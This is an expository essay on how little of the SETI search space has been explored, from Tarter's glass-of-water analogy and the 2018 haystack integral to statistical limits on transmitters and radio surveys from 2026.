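# The cosmic haystack: how little of the SETI search space has been explored

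## Tarter's glass of water and the silence it answers

In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, astronomers look for signs of technology beyond the Earth, because no instrument can detect intelligence itself across interstellar distances. These signs are called technosignatures, and they include radio signals and waste heat. Most searches have looked for artificial radio signals. Frank Drake made the first such search, Project Ozma, in 1960, when he used a radio telescope in Green Bank, West Virginia, to observe two nearby Sun-like stars. *SETI turns 50* (Tarter, Agrawal, Ackermann and colleagues, 2010) reports that astronomers ran well over 100 search programmes in the following fifty years, and that none of them detected a technosignature.

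Jill Tarter, the astronomer who led SETI research at the SETI Institute in California until 2012, has a well-known answer to people who find that record discouraging. In Discover's *The Alien Seekers of SETI Are Just Getting Started* (2010), Tarter asked readers to imagine not knowing whether the oceans held any fish, and dipping a single eight-ounce glass in the water to find out. The glass might catch a fish, but if it came up empty, hardly anybody would decide that there were none. In an interview carried by WGBH (2012), Tarter said, "You just haven't searched very well yet," and cited a mathematical model of the search that makes fifty years of work equivalent to one such glass out of the Earth's oceans.

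A small empty sample cannot show that the whole is empty, and this part of Tarter's analogy needs no calculation. The analogy also implies that SETI has searched as small a fraction of its search space as a glass of water is of the ocean. Whether that is true depends on how the search space is defined.

### What a radio search does

A radio telescope collects power from a small patch of sky over some band of frequencies. A spectrometer splits the band into narrow channels, each perhaps a hertz wide, and software looks for a channel with more power than noise would produce. *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)* (Tarter 2001) surveyed machines with around a hundred million channels. The software also has to follow signals that drift from one channel to the next, because the transmitter and the Earth accelerate relative to each other, which changes the signal's Doppler shift.

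The channels are narrow because natural sources don't produce signals that narrow. Atoms and molecules in a cloud of gas move at different speeds, which smears any natural spectral line over a range of frequencies. Even the narrowest natural lines, which come from masers (clouds of gas that amplify microwaves), are about 300 hertz wide. Human transmitters easily produce narrower signals, so a narrowband signal, one that occupies only a few hertz, would be good evidence of a transmitter. It also takes little power to make such a signal conspicuous. A star like the Sun emits only about a kilowatt per hertz at radio frequencies, and the carrier waves of ordinary television and FM stations outshine it by a factor of a million or more.

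The Earth is full of transmitters too. To rule them out, Project Phoenix, the SETI Institute's search of some 800 nearby stars, used two telescopes far apart. A signal had to appear at both, with the small difference in Doppler shift that a source at the target star would produce. Between February 1995 and March 2001, Tarter reports, Phoenix registered 1,074,402 candidate signals. Only 685 passed the two-telescope test, and none survived the checks that followed, most often because the signal was still there when the telescope pointed away from the star. In 1997, when lightning had disabled the second dish, Tarter's team spent most of a day on a signal that turned out to come from a spacecraft orbiting the Sun.

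The distance at which such a search could detect a transmitter depends on the transmitter's brightness and the search's sensitivity. Brightness is usually measured as equivalent isotropically radiated power (EIRP), the power a transmitter would need to look equally bright if it radiated equally in all directions. Concentrating power into a beam raises the EIRP. The planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico transmitted about one megawatt, and its dish concentrated that power by a factor of about 20 million, for an EIRP of 2×10^13 watts. That figure applies only within the beam, and an observer outside it would have received almost nothing.

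On the receiving side, the minimum detectable flux is the weakest power per unit area that a search would register. The two are related by distance *d*:

flux = EIRP / (4π*d*²)

According to *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020–2030* (Margot, Croft and colleagues, 2019), most large radio telescopes could detect an Arecibo radar about 500 light years away with five minutes of observing. At that distance the formula gives a flux of roughly 7×10^-26 watts per square metre. Because flux falls with the square of the distance, a transmitter a thousand times as powerful would be detectable only about 32 times as far away, at 16,000 light years. For the same reason, a telescope that can detect a quarter of the flux reaches twice as far and covers eight times the volume of space.

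### The silence

In 1983 the novelist and physicist David Brin gave the lack of any evidence of extraterrestrial intelligence its usual name, the Great Silence. The silence is puzzling only if we expect to hear something. Soon after Ozma, Drake wrote an equation for the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that could communicate. It multiplies the rate at which suitable stars form by a series of fractions (stars with planets, planets with life, and so on) and by the average time a communicating civilisation lasts. According to Discover, guesses at an early meeting ranged from 1,000 to 100 million. The supposed conflict between such numbers and the absence of any discovery is what people usually mean by the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

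"Silence" can mean simply that nobody has found a signal. Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018), in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, complain that readers often take it to mean that astronomers have searched the sky thoroughly and established that few or no obvious signals exist. Several authors have built on this stronger reading. The physicist Frank Tipler, who also argues from the absence of aliens on Earth, treated SETI's "failure" as a reason to stop looking. Paul Davies took it as a reason to change search strategies, and Brin as a reason to rethink the field's assumptions.

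Tarter's analogy is a reply to the stronger reading of the silence. Tarter (2007), in *The evolution of life in the Universe*, wrote that the many explanations proposed for the Great Silence "are not yet required." On this view there is nothing to explain, since fifty years of searching would have produced the same data whether the Galaxy had many transmitters or none. This is easy to see for Ozma, in which Drake observed two stars over a small range of frequencies for about two months and could have expected to succeed only if nearly every star had somebody transmitting. Whether a hundred further programmes have changed the position is harder to judge without estimating the fraction of the search space they have covered.

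Tarter accepts that a null result could count. On retiring, she called the glass of water "an experiment that could work" in *SETI didn't make contact but I'm not giving up*, and said that if it failed, the right conclusion would be that the sampling was inadequate. She also predicted that a few decades would be enough for a search to either succeed or give a conclusive negative, provided searchers are looking for the right thing.

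### From a haystack to nine dimensions

The haystack metaphor is older than the ocean one. The earliest printed use of "cosmic haystack" that Wright and colleagues found is a *Christian Science Monitor* headline from December 1977. Just over a year later, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had proposed radio searches with Giuseppe Cocconi in 1959, described the early searchers in the magazine *Cosmic Search* as people who had walked past the haystack and "picked up a few handfuls of straw". The needle is one detectable sign of alien technology, and a single civilisation may leave many.

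Wolfe and colleagues turned the haystack metaphor into a diagram in 1981. They started with a longer list of properties a signal might have, then removed three by considering only obvious signals that are always on and receivers that accept any polarisation. They also replaced the three dimensions of space with a single count of targets. That left a block with three axes (directions searched, frequency and sensitivity), and each search programme could be drawn as a smaller block inside it. The diagram made programmes easy to compare, but it left out intermittent and unusual signals.

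Tarter put the missing axes back in 2007 and arrived at nine. Scientific American's *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* explains several of them by comparison with an ordinary radio, and the whole list goes into everyday words without much loss:

- **Where is the transmitter?** This takes three dimensions, two for its direction on the sky and one for its distance.
- **When is it on?** A beacon that sweeps past the Earth for a minute each year will escape almost any search.
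- **How is the wave polarised?** A radio wave can rotate clockwise or anticlockwise as it travels, and a receiver built for one sense misses the other. Tarter counts two dimensions here.
- **What station is it on?** This is the frequency.
- **Is it AM, FM or something else?** This is the modulation, the way in which the sender varies the wave to carry information.
- **How faint is it?** Nobody knows the transmitter's power or distance, so nobody knows how sensitive a receiver has to be.

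A searcher has to be right about all of these at once, so the fractions multiply. Looking at a tenth of the stars over a tenth of the frequencies for a tenth of the time covers a thousandth of the possibilities. The haystack fraction is the volume searched across all these dimensions, divided by the total volume.

### Where the glass comes from

The estimate behind the glass of water comes from the 2010 paper, and Margot and colleagues, including Tarter, set out its inputs. The haystack has 10^11 stars, about the number in the Galaxy, and 9 billion channels, each one hertz wide, covering 1 to 10 gigahertz. The sky is quiet in this range. Below it the Galaxy's own radio noise rises steeply, and above it water vapour and oxygen in the atmosphere interfere. The calculation allows 100 modulation schemes and 100 values of dispersion, the delay that thin interstellar gas imposes on lower frequencies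 and that a searcher must undo to recover a short pulse. It also assumes a transmitter of Arecibo's class, so the only question of sensitivity is whether a survey could have detected such a transmitter at a given star.

The four counts multiply to 9×10^24 combinations, before accounting for when a transmitter was on. Phoenix searched 800 stars, or 8 in a billion, from 1.2 to 3 gigahertz, a fifth of the band. If it covered one of the hundred modulation schemes and one of the hundred dispersion values, it searched about 1.6×10^-13 of the combinations. Both hundreds look like round numbers chosen for convenience. Had the 2010 paper allowed ten of each, every fraction would have been a hundred times larger.

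The paper's estimate for all searches up to 2010 ranged from 5×10^-26 to 1.5×10^-18 of the haystack. As a share of the Earth's oceans, that is between 0.07 millilitres, about a drop, and 2,100 litres. The geometric mean is 0.4 litres, a bit under two eight-ounce glasses. The glass is therefore near the middle of a very wide range, whose upper end is not far below the hot tub or small swimming pool that Wright and colleagues calculated in 2018 for a different haystack.

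Margot and colleagues attribute the range to the transmitter's lifetime, which the 2010 paper assumed could be anything between 100 years and 3 billion years. The arithmetic supports this, because the range and the assumed lifetimes both span a factor of exactly 3×10^7. Lifetime must then be a single factor that scales the whole answer and accounts for all of the spread, so the range leaves out any uncertainty in the other inputs.

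Margot and colleagues do not say which lifetime gives the drop and which gives the hot tub. A transmitter that runs for billions of years is more likely to be on when somebody looks, which would make each observation count for more and give the hot tub. But if the time axis of the haystack is as long as the transmitter's life, an hour of observing covers a smaller share of a long life than of a short one, and the long-lived transmitter gives the drop. On either reading, the 0.4 litres corresponds to a transmitter that lasts about 550,000 years, the geometric mean of the two extremes. That is a reasonable choice when an unknown spans seven powers of ten, but it is not an estimate of how long transmitters last. With another choice of lifetime, Tarter could as fairly have compared the search to a thimble or a bathtub of water.

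This spread hardly matters for Tarter's purpose. A bathtub of seawater with no fish in it is no better a reason than a glass for concluding that the ocean has none. Margot and colleagues are right that the searched fraction stays tiny under any reasonable choice of inputs. The spread matters much more to anyone using the number to estimate how common transmitters could be without our having noticed one.

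The number also seems inconsistent with Tarter's forecast of a conclusive search within a few decades. *SETI turns 50* estimates that search capability has improved by at least 14 orders of magnitude since Ozma. If the searched volume grew by another 14 orders of magnitude, the 0.4 litres would become 40 cubic kilometres, in an ocean of 1.3 billion, and about 99.999997 per cent of the haystack would remain unsearched. Yet 40 cubic kilometres of real seawater would be enough to settle whether the ocean contains fish.

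## The 2018 calculation and the objections to it

The glass-of-water comparison came from multiplying counts of stars, channels and modulation schemes. In 2018, after Tarter suggested the project, Wright and colleagues replaced the counts with an integral over a continuous space and published a script so anyone could repeat the calculation with other numbers. The work began as a final project in a graduate course at Penn State. Astronomers still use the script. In *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point*, Sheikh, Hort and colleagues (2026) ran it with its default bounds to rate a survey they expect to take four years.

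### A search that has barely begun

According to Wright and colleagues, a search for something new normally starts with limits so weak that they look silly, and later experiments tighten them. Their example is the first upper limit on neutrinos from the Sun, which was far above the flux that anybody expected. A reviewer compared the experiment to standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon and concluding that it was more than eight feet away. Wright and colleagues argue that the person on the mountain did learn something about the Moon. They regard SETI's null results in the same way, as real limits that are much too weak to show that SETI has failed.

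To show how weak this limit is, they imagine space filled with one-megawatt transmitters that broadcast continuously in all directions. They calculate that the transmitters could be as close as 0.27 parsecs apart (a parsec is 3.26 light years) without contradicting a survey of 692 nearby stars by Breakthrough Listen, a privately funded search programme. The true limit is even weaker. The paper gives the survey's detection range for such a transmitter as 2.7 parsecs, which seems to be a unit error, since its own formula gives 0.0135 parsecs. With the correction, the transmitters could be only about 300 times the Earth–Sun distance apart.

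People who hold this view don't think the search is hopeless. Wright and colleagues point out that only someone trying to prove there are no needles has to search the whole haystack. Tarter told Cruddas and Lish (2021), in *In Search of Contact*, that people might have to accept that we are alone if they explored until they were too tired to continue, but that to answer the question today "would be religion and not science".

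The resulting advice is to cover as much sky and as many frequencies as possible. *Breakthrough Listen's Automated Commensal Technosignature Survey with MeerKAT* (Czech, MacMahon and colleagues, 2026) cites the haystack to argue for large surveys that don't favour particular targets. The system it describes analyses data that the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa collects for other astronomers. The system has observed about 360,000 different objects and adds roughly 29,000 a month.

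### Nine dimensions, eight of them in the integral

The 2018 list of dimensions differs slightly from Tarter's. It counts polarisation as one dimension instead of two and adds transmission bandwidth, the range of frequencies over which one signal spreads. The total is still nine, but Wright and colleagues integrate over only eight because modulation has no scale on which to measure the distance between, for example, AM and FM. They suggest thinking of modulation as a line with many separate eight-dimensional haystacks along it, and they choose the one containing signals of constant strength and bandwidth with at most a modest Doppler drift. The software could miss other kinds of signal even if a telescope recorded them, but those signals lie outside this haystack and do not affect the fraction.

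| Dimension | What the haystack includes |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | transmitters with an EIRP above 10^13 W |
| Distance | 0 to 10 kiloparsecs (about 33,000 light years) |
| Direction (two dimensions) | the whole sky |
| Central frequency | 10 MHz to 115 GHz |
| Transmission bandwidth | 0 to 20 MHz |
| Repetition period | continuous signals to one arrival a year |
| Polarisation | all |
| Modulation | held fixed |

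The power threshold matches the Arecibo radar, and 10 kiloparsecs is roughly the distance to the centre of the Galaxy. The lowest frequency is near the point where the ionosphere starts to block radio waves, and the highest is the upper limit of the receivers at the Green Bank Telescope. Wright and colleagues admit they chose the frequency range and the 20 MHz limit somewhat arbitrarily.

With these bounds the total volume is

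V = (4π Ω *d*^5 / 5 EIRP) × B × F × T

where Ω is the whole sky (4π steradians), *d* the greatest distance, EIRP the threshold power, B the greatest transmission bandwidth, F the width of the frequency range and T the longest repetition period. The distance appears to the fifth power for two reasons. Space contributes *d*^3. The other *d*^2 comes from the sensitivity axis, which runs in units of one divided by flux: the farther away a transmitter of threshold power is, the fainter it looks, and the more sensitivity a complete search needs. The result is 6.4×10^116 m^5 Hz^2 s W^-1, an odd unit that simply multiplies the units of all the axes together.

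### One survey, factor by factor

Breakthrough Listen's survey of 692 stars used the Green Bank Telescope between 1.1 and 1.9 GHz. Its channels were 2.7 Hz wide, and it could detect a signal as faint as 17 janskys in one channel (a jansky is 10^-26 watts per square metre per hertz). The beams covered 10.6 square degrees in all. Wright and colleagues count 300 seconds of observing for each star and calculate that the survey covered 2.4×10^98 units of the haystack, or 3.8×10^-19 of the total.

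Their full integral has six parts, but for this survey it reduces almost exactly to a product of five simple factors. The table below compares them with the factors for a very different survey, made towards the Orion Molecular Cloud with the Murchison Widefield Array (MWA), a low-frequency telescope in Western Australia. The MWA survey could detect 2 janskys in 10 kHz channels. It covered 625 square degrees and a band of about 31 MHz for three hours.

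| Factor | How to calculate it | 692 stars | Orion field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and power | (5/3) × (critical distance / 10 kpc)^2 | 3.0×10^-5 | 7.0×10^-8 |
| Sky | area / whole sky | 2.6×10^-4 | 1.5×10^-2 |
| Frequency | band / 115 GHz | 7.0×10^-3 | 2.7×10^-4 |
| Bandwidth | 2 × √(channel width / 20 MHz) | 7.3×10^-4 | 4.5×10^-2 |
| Time | time on target / one year | 9.5×10^-6 | 3.4×10^-4 |
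| Product | | 3.8×10^-19 | 4.3×10^-18 |

A survey can detect a transmitter of the threshold power out to a critical distance, which is about 43 parsecs for the 692-star survey and only 2 parsecs for the Orion field. Beyond that distance, the survey can detect only stronger transmitters, and these account for nearly all of the distance-and-power factor. At 10 kiloparsecs, a transmitter would need an EIRP of about 5×10^17 watts, some 55,000 times Arecibo's, for the 692-star survey to detect it.

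The bandwidth factor is small because a signal spread over many channels has to be detected against the noise in all of them. Sensitivity therefore falls with the square root of the number of channels, and averaging this loss over every bandwidth up to 20 MHz gives the formula in the table. The time factor assumes that 300 seconds of observing can catch only signals that repeat at least every 300 seconds.

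### Eight thousand litres

The searches that Wright and colleagues tabulated together cover 6.0×10^-18 of the haystack. If the haystack were Earth's oceans, that would be about 8,000 litres, between a large hot tub and a small swimming pool. Five-sixths of the total comes from the Orion survey and an earlier MWA survey towards the Galactic centre, each of which took a few hours. Grossman's *We may not have found aliens yet because we've barely begun looking* reported 7,700 litres, a figure from the preprint.

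Some summaries give the single survey's figure as the total. AAS Nova, a digest of astronomy research, gives 3.8×10^-19 as the fraction searched so far and compares it to a small swimming pool, but that fraction of the oceans is only about 500 litres.

Tarter also revised her estimate of a glass of water, telling Cruddas and Lish in 2021 that the answer would "now be more like a small hot tub" because technology had improved so fast. Better technology explains only part of the increase. Wright and colleagues included surveys made after Tarter's 2010 estimate, but they also measured a different haystack, so comparing the two volumes of water doesn't show how much progress SETI made in between.

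The hot tub comparison was out of date by 2020. In *A SETI Survey of the Vela Region using the Murchison Widefield Array*, Tremblay and Tingay (2020) used 17 hours of data on a field of 400 square degrees and calculated a searched fraction of about 2×10^-16 by the 2018 method. If the whole search space were the Earth's oceans, that would be about 270,000 litres, more than 30 times the total for all the searches in the 2018 table. They still concluded that SETI "has a long way to go".

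### What the fraction gives weight to

Tremblay and Tingay describe the haystack fraction as a metric that needs no significant assumptions. Houston, Siemion and Croft (2021), in *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI*, disagree, and their argument is stronger. An integral over a volume treats every cell of equal size as equally likely to contain a signal. Houston and colleagues ask whether a transmitter is ten million times as likely to use a bandwidth between 10 and 20 MHz as a bandwidth of 1 Hz. Signals narrower than 10 Hz, the kind most radio searches look for, make up one two-millionth of this haystack. Frequencies above 10 GHz make up 91 per cent of it, and half of it lies beyond 8.7 kiloparsecs.

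This weighting produces strange comparisons between surveys. For a given telescope and observing time, narrower channels lower the minimum detectable flux, which raises the distance-and-power factor, but they lower the bandwidth factor by the same amount. A search therefore gains nothing in this metric from the narrow channels that let it pick out a faint narrowband signal. The Orion survey has 11 times the haystack fraction of the 692-star survey, yet the 692-star survey could detect an Arecibo-class narrowband transmitter within a volume of space about 150 times larger.

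Position on the sky makes no difference to the calculation either. Breakthrough Listen's later survey of 1,327 stars reached a fraction of 1.23×10^-18 in its best band, but *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2019) objects that the metric treats a nearby star and a patch of apparently blank sky the same. In an extreme case, Sheikh and colleagues plan to watch the point opposite the Sun, because anybody in that direction would see the Earth cross the Sun's face and might choose that moment to send a signal. If they are right, their narrow strip of sky is worth far more than its area suggests, but the 2018 script gives the whole four-year survey a fraction between 5.1×10^-21 and 3.1×10^-20, or 7 to 41 litres.

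The fraction is also a poor guide to a survey's equipment. *SETI in the Spatio-Temporal Survey Domain* (2019) applied the metric to optical surveys and found fractions 10 to 100 times those of typical radio searches. Evryscope, which uses 7-centimetre telescopes, had a fraction close to that of a survey with an 8.4-metre mirror.

Houston and colleagues' most damaging objection is to the distance limit. The total volume grows as the fifth power of the limit and the searched volume only as the third, so the fraction searched falls as the square of the limit. Cutting the limit from 10 kiloparsecs to 1 would multiply every fraction by about 100 and raise the 8,000 litres to 800,000, without any extra observing. They call this "troubling", and add that no realistic receiver could bring the fraction close to one. The table supports that claim, since the 692-star survey would have searched only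 about 2×10^-8 of the haystack even if it had covered the whole sky, at every frequency, for a full year and with the same sensitivity.

Wright and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that their numbers are very sensitive to the bounds, and that the haystack includes vast stretches of interstellar space where there is no particular reason to expect a transmitter. They say the completeness is many orders of magnitude higher for continuous signals from nearby stars. If the haystack contains only continuous signals that fit within one channel, two of the five factors, time and bandwidth, drop out, and the fraction for the 692-star survey rises from 3.8×10^-19 to 5×10^-11. Limiting the haystack to 43 parsecs as well raises the fraction to 2×10^-6, and limiting it to the target stars raises it to 0.7 per cent. Within the survey's own band, the search of those stars was complete for transmitters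 of Arecibo's power.

The calculation also makes a concession in the opposite direction, by assuming that each survey's software would have flagged a signal as wide as 20 MHz as artificial. Wright and colleagues call this assumption "likely quite generous". *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) gives reason to think it is very generous, because radio searches have concentrated on narrowband signals since they began, and a wide signal is much harder to tell from the natural radio emission of an active star. If the software in the 692-star survey could recognise only signals within a single 2.7 Hz channel, the bandwidth factor would fall about 5,400-fold, and the survey's 500 litres would shrink to less than half of Tarter's glass.

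So the fraction can change by many powers of ten in either direction even if the observations stay the same. Like Tarter's estimate, it still shows that astronomers have not searched thoroughly for every kind of radio signal. But it is not the probability that a search would have found a transmitter if one existed.

### Weighting the haystack by a guess

Houston and colleagues propose fixing the metric by weighting each combination of transmitter properties by its probability, so that the integral becomes an average over the signals a sender might plausibly use. This requires a prior distribution, which specifies how likely each value of frequency, bandwidth and the other properties is before any search.

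They also change what they average. In place of sensitivity they put the chance that a survey would detect a transmitter of a reference power at each distance. That chance falls to zero beyond the survey's range, so nobody has to choose an outer limit. Multiplying by the density of stars gives the number of stars within reach, and the rest follows:

expected detections = stars within reach × fraction of stars with a transmitting civilisation × fraction of the time that its beam points at us

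The sum runs over all observations. Houston and colleagues call a search complete when it should have produced one detection, so the new search fraction is the expected number of detections. Their list of properties adds the signal's drift rate and the transmitter's dwell time, which is how long a sweeping beam stays on one target. They suggest dwell times of one minute to one hour.

The drawback is that someone has to guess the prior. Houston and colleagues accept that different arguments could lead to very different but defensible distributions, and they left the recalculation of past surveys for later work. Some choice is unavoidable, because giving every hertz of bandwidth equal weight is itself a choice. Giving every factor of ten equal weight would look just as neutral, and it would make a signal 1 to 10 Hz wide as likely as one 1 to 10 MHz wide.

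Another difficulty with their formula is that it includes the fraction of stars with a transmitting civilisation, which is what SETI is trying to find out. Astronomers who assume different fractions could use the same observations and disagree about whether the search is nearly complete or barely started. The formula is more useful for testing an assumed fraction. An astronomer can calculate how many detections the searches should have made if that fraction were correct, then ask whether finding none is surprising.

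### Haystacks that nobody has listed

A prior can only cover possibilities that somebody has thought of. In *The Search for Technosignatures*, Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) call their table of dimensions "a" haystack rather than "the" haystack, because some dimensions may be missing. Their haystack is already much larger than the 2018 one. Neutrinos, gravitational waves or an inscribed physical object could carry the message. The sender could encode information in the polarisation of light or the twist of its wavefront, and could be addressing everyone, one recipient or a network of relays. A heavily compressed message would look like noise to anyone who did not know the code.

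Vidal and colleagues point out that the search volume grows exponentially as dimensions are added. This weakens any argument based only on how small the searched fraction is. Adding another possible way to send a message makes the fraction smaller without providing any new evidence about whether anyone is sending one. A new dimension matters only to the extent that senders might use it, which again depends on the prior.

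Haqq-Misra (2026), in *Framing the Possibility Space for Technosignature Searches*, sorts technosignatures by whether they lie in the region we can observe today and whether we would recognise them. The paper gives the swimming pool as an example of the easiest case, in which both are true and astronomers only have to keep looking. A technosignature can also lie within the region we observe but be undetectable with our instruments. Astronomers already observe the planet TRAPPIST-1 e, for instance, but no existing or foreseeable telescope could detect a belt of satellites around it like the Earth's. Other technology might have so little in common with ours that nobody would think to put it on a list of dimensions, and it would then be missing from both the numerator and the denominator of any haystack fraction. Haqq-Misra regards the odds people assign to these cases as subjective, since scientists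 will choose different values even with data to inform them.

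## What the radio searches do rule out

Astronomers can test an assumed population of transmitters without knowing how large the haystack is. If that population should have produced a dozen detections in a search that found none, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, even if the search covered a tiny share of the haystack. Similarly, an opinion poll's margin of error depends on how many people answered and hardly at all on the size of the country.

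If a fraction *f* of stars have a transmitter that a survey would detect, the chance of finding nothing at *n* stars is (1 − *f*)^*n*. This is close to e^(−*nf*) when *f* is small, and it drops to 5 per cent when *nf* reaches 3. An astronomer who finds nothing at *n* stars can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that *f* is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This limit holds only if the stars are a fair sample, and only for transmitters that the survey would have detected.

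### The same survey, different populations

Breakthrough Listen's search of 692 nearby stars would have detected any powerful enough transmitter whose continuous narrowband signal, between 1.1 and 1.9 GHz, reached the Earth during the observations. Wright and colleagues put the threshold at an EIRP of about 5.2×10^12 watts. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.4 per cent of similar stars have such a transmitter. If one star in a hundred had one, the survey would have had a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one.

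Grimaldi and Marcy (2018), in *Bayesian approach to SETI*, give a tighter limit of about 0.1 per cent from the same survey. But at that rate the survey would have detected nothing about half the time, so it can't exclude 0.1 per cent with much confidence. They also say the limit falls to 0.01 per cent if transmitters are spread evenly between 1 and 10 GHz. This seems wrong, because the survey covered only an eleventh of that band and would have missed most of those transmitters. The limit should instead rise to about 5 per cent.

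The same null result constrains far less tightly the number of one-megawatt transmitters that broadcast in all directions and are scattered through space. It shows only that their mean spacing exceeds 0.27 parsecs, and correcting the apparent unit error makes that minimum far smaller. More than 400 of them could be closer than the nearest star under the published limit, and billions could be under the corrected one.

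The limit is even weaker for needles spread evenly through the whole 2018 haystack. All the searches that Wright and colleagues tabulated cover 6.0×10^-18 of it. By the rule of three, finding nothing in that fraction rules out only totals above about 5×10^17 needles, or five million for every star in the Galaxy. This is just an illustration, because the haystack fraction is weighted by sensitivity and is not the probability of finding a given needle. By a similar calculation, finding no fish in Tarter's eight-ounce glass of seawater is good evidence against an ocean with more than 13 fish per litre.

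### Searches in 2026

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) has searched many more stars. Margot (2026), in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, reports on 151 targets that the group observed with the Green Bank Telescope between 1.15 and 1.73 GHz. The beam also took in the stars around and behind each target, for a total of 70,857 stars. Software detected about 106 million narrowband signals and attributed 99.5 per cent of them to human transmitters. People checked the rest by eye and reached the same conclusion.

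Margot's team measured how many signals its software misses by adding 10,000 artificial ones to the data. The software recovered 94 per cent of them, or 98.7 per cent outside the frequencies with the densest interference. Corrected for missed signals, the null result implies that fewer than 6.3×10^-5 of the stars within 20,000 light years, or about one in 16,000, have a detectable transmitter. To be detectable at that distance, a transmitter needs an EIRP above 5×10^16 watts, more than 2,000 times Arecibo's. Within 1 kiloparsec (about 3,300 light years), about 60 times Arecibo's EIRP would be enough, but the team observed fewer stars in that range, so the limit is weaker, at 6.6×10^-4.

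The UCLA limit is nearly 70 times tighter than the one from the 692 stars, but it applies to transmitters almost 10,000 times as powerful. If it held for all of the Galaxy's 10^11 stars, it would still allow six million stars with such transmitters. It also assumes that each transmitter always points at the Earth. For transmitters that do so 1 per cent of the time, the limit weakens a hundredfold, to about one star in 160. The 94 per cent figure describes only the software. Gas between the stars makes radio sources twinkle, and Margot estimates that a signal from outside the plane of the Galaxy has about a 30 per cent chance of being detected if it is just at the detection threshold.

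The efficiency test also casts doubt on other surveys. Margot's team simulated a widely used method that averages 51 successive spectra before looking for signals. A drifting signal smears across several channels during the averaging, and the efficiency fell to 25.3 per cent at drift rates of ±2 hertz per second and 5.7 per cent at ±8.88. Sheikh and colleagues describe related faults in turboSETI, Breakthrough Listen's search program. In one test on Green Bank data, a detection threshold nominally set at 10 times the noise was actually 33 times. The claim that the 692-star search was complete is therefore better supported for the telescope than for the software. If the search recovered only a quarter of the signals within its reach, its limit would rise from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent.

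Sheikh and colleagues' survey of the point opposite the Sun, using the Allen Telescope Array in California, tests for a more specific group of senders, those who time their signals to when they see the Earth cross the Sun's face. Its planned observations cover at most 3.1×10^-20 of the 2018 haystack, but earlier searches barely tested for these senders. Two large sky surveys, META and BETA, probably observed that point for 0.0004 per cent of their time, by accident.

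Three nights of pilot observations in 2023 found nothing. Gerrard and Sheikh (2026), in *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point*, report that the full survey had completed about 12 per cent of its 87,660 planned pointings by 12 September 2026. The team had analysed two-thirds of the observing sessions and found 25 drifting narrowband signals that were brighter towards the anti-solar point than in a comparison beam. Fourteen of the signals come from one position and the rest from nine others, and the team plans to observe all ten positions again. In Project Phoenix, 685 signals passed a stricter test, but none was confirmed as extraterrestrial.

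If the completed survey also finds nothing, it will rule out Arecibo-class beacons only out to somewhere between 32 and 79 light years, in the central tenth of the strip of sky from which Earth can be seen crossing the Sun. At the density of stars near the Sun, that region contains about three stars. The survey therefore mainly tests for much more powerful beacons farther away.

Interference makes all these searches harder. The Allen survey discards about 14 per cent of its frequency band because human transmitters crowd that part. Prabu, DeBoer and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity Lost in Searching for Technosignatures*, argue that satellites are steadily reducing what astronomers can search from Earth. Using public orbital data, they calculate that satellites occupied roughly twice the share of possible pointings within a telescope's field of view in 2025 as in 2008. They count every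 such pointing as lost, whether or not the satellite is transmitting at the relevant frequency, because a satellite's signal can be narrow and drift as a technosignature would.

Faint emissions from many satellites also add up and raise the noise in the receiver. The volume of space a telescope can search falls as the noise to the power 3/2, so a 10 per cent rise in noise reduces it by 13 per cent. Astronomers lose more by avoiding frequencies they expect to be unusable, such as those of the ORBCOMM communication satellites, a habit Prabu and colleagues call self-censorship.

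Prabu and colleagues' direct evidence is weaker than these calculations. They checked how much data standard software had flagged as interference in 9,594 observations by the MWA telescope between 2014 and 2024, sorted into 14 groups by frequency and antenna layout. Interference rose in seven groups and showed no clear trend in the other seven. The MWA accounts for five-sixths of the 2018 haystack total, while the limits on nearby stars come from other telescopes at higher frequencies. Losing MWA observations to interference would therefore slow the growth of the haystack fraction more than it would affect those limits. Prabu and colleagues recommend protecting the far side of the Moon, where the Moon blocks transmissions from Earth and its satellites.

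### From silence to a number of signals

The rule of three gives only an upper limit. To calculate the probability that transmitters exist, astronomers can use Bayes' theorem. They assign each hypothesis a prior probability, then work out its likelihood, the chance that the search would find nothing if that hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the search.

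Finding nothing is therefore evidence against a hypothesis only to the extent that this result would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true. If 1 per cent of stars had a transmitter of the kind the 692-star survey could detect, the survey would have had a 0.1 per cent chance of finding nothing. If one star in a million had one, the chance would have been 99.9 per cent. The null result makes the first hypothesis about a thousand times less credible relative to the second. It barely helps distinguish between one star in a million and none, since the survey would almost certainly find nothing in either case.

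Grimaldi and Marcy applied this method to the whole Galaxy to estimate *k*, the average number of artificial signals crossing the Earth at any time. They imagined a survey of the whole sky between 1 and 2 GHz that could detect, out to a chosen distance, transmitters broadcasting in all directions with Arecibo's EIRP.

Their prior gives equal weight to every factor of ten in *k*, because nobody knows even its rough scale. They set the upper limit from earlier searches, which they take to have excluded such transmitters within about 40 light years. They set the lower limit at about 4×10^-9 to make the prior as uninformative as possible about whether any signal reaches us. If a fraction π of the Galaxy's transmitters lies within the survey's range, the survey should make π*k* detections on average, and the likelihood of none is e^(−π*k*). Finding nothing therefore rules out values of *k* far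 above 1/π but is almost no evidence against values far below it.

For a range of 1,000 light years, their figures imply that π is about one in 3,000. If 100 signals were crossing the Earth, the survey would make an average of only 0.03 detections, and it would find nothing 97 per cent of the time. Finding no signals out to 1,000 light years therefore still leaves a probability of more than 10 per cent that *k* exceeds 100. Their prior put that probability at about 34 per cent, and it falls mainly because the null result excludes values in the many thousands and millions.

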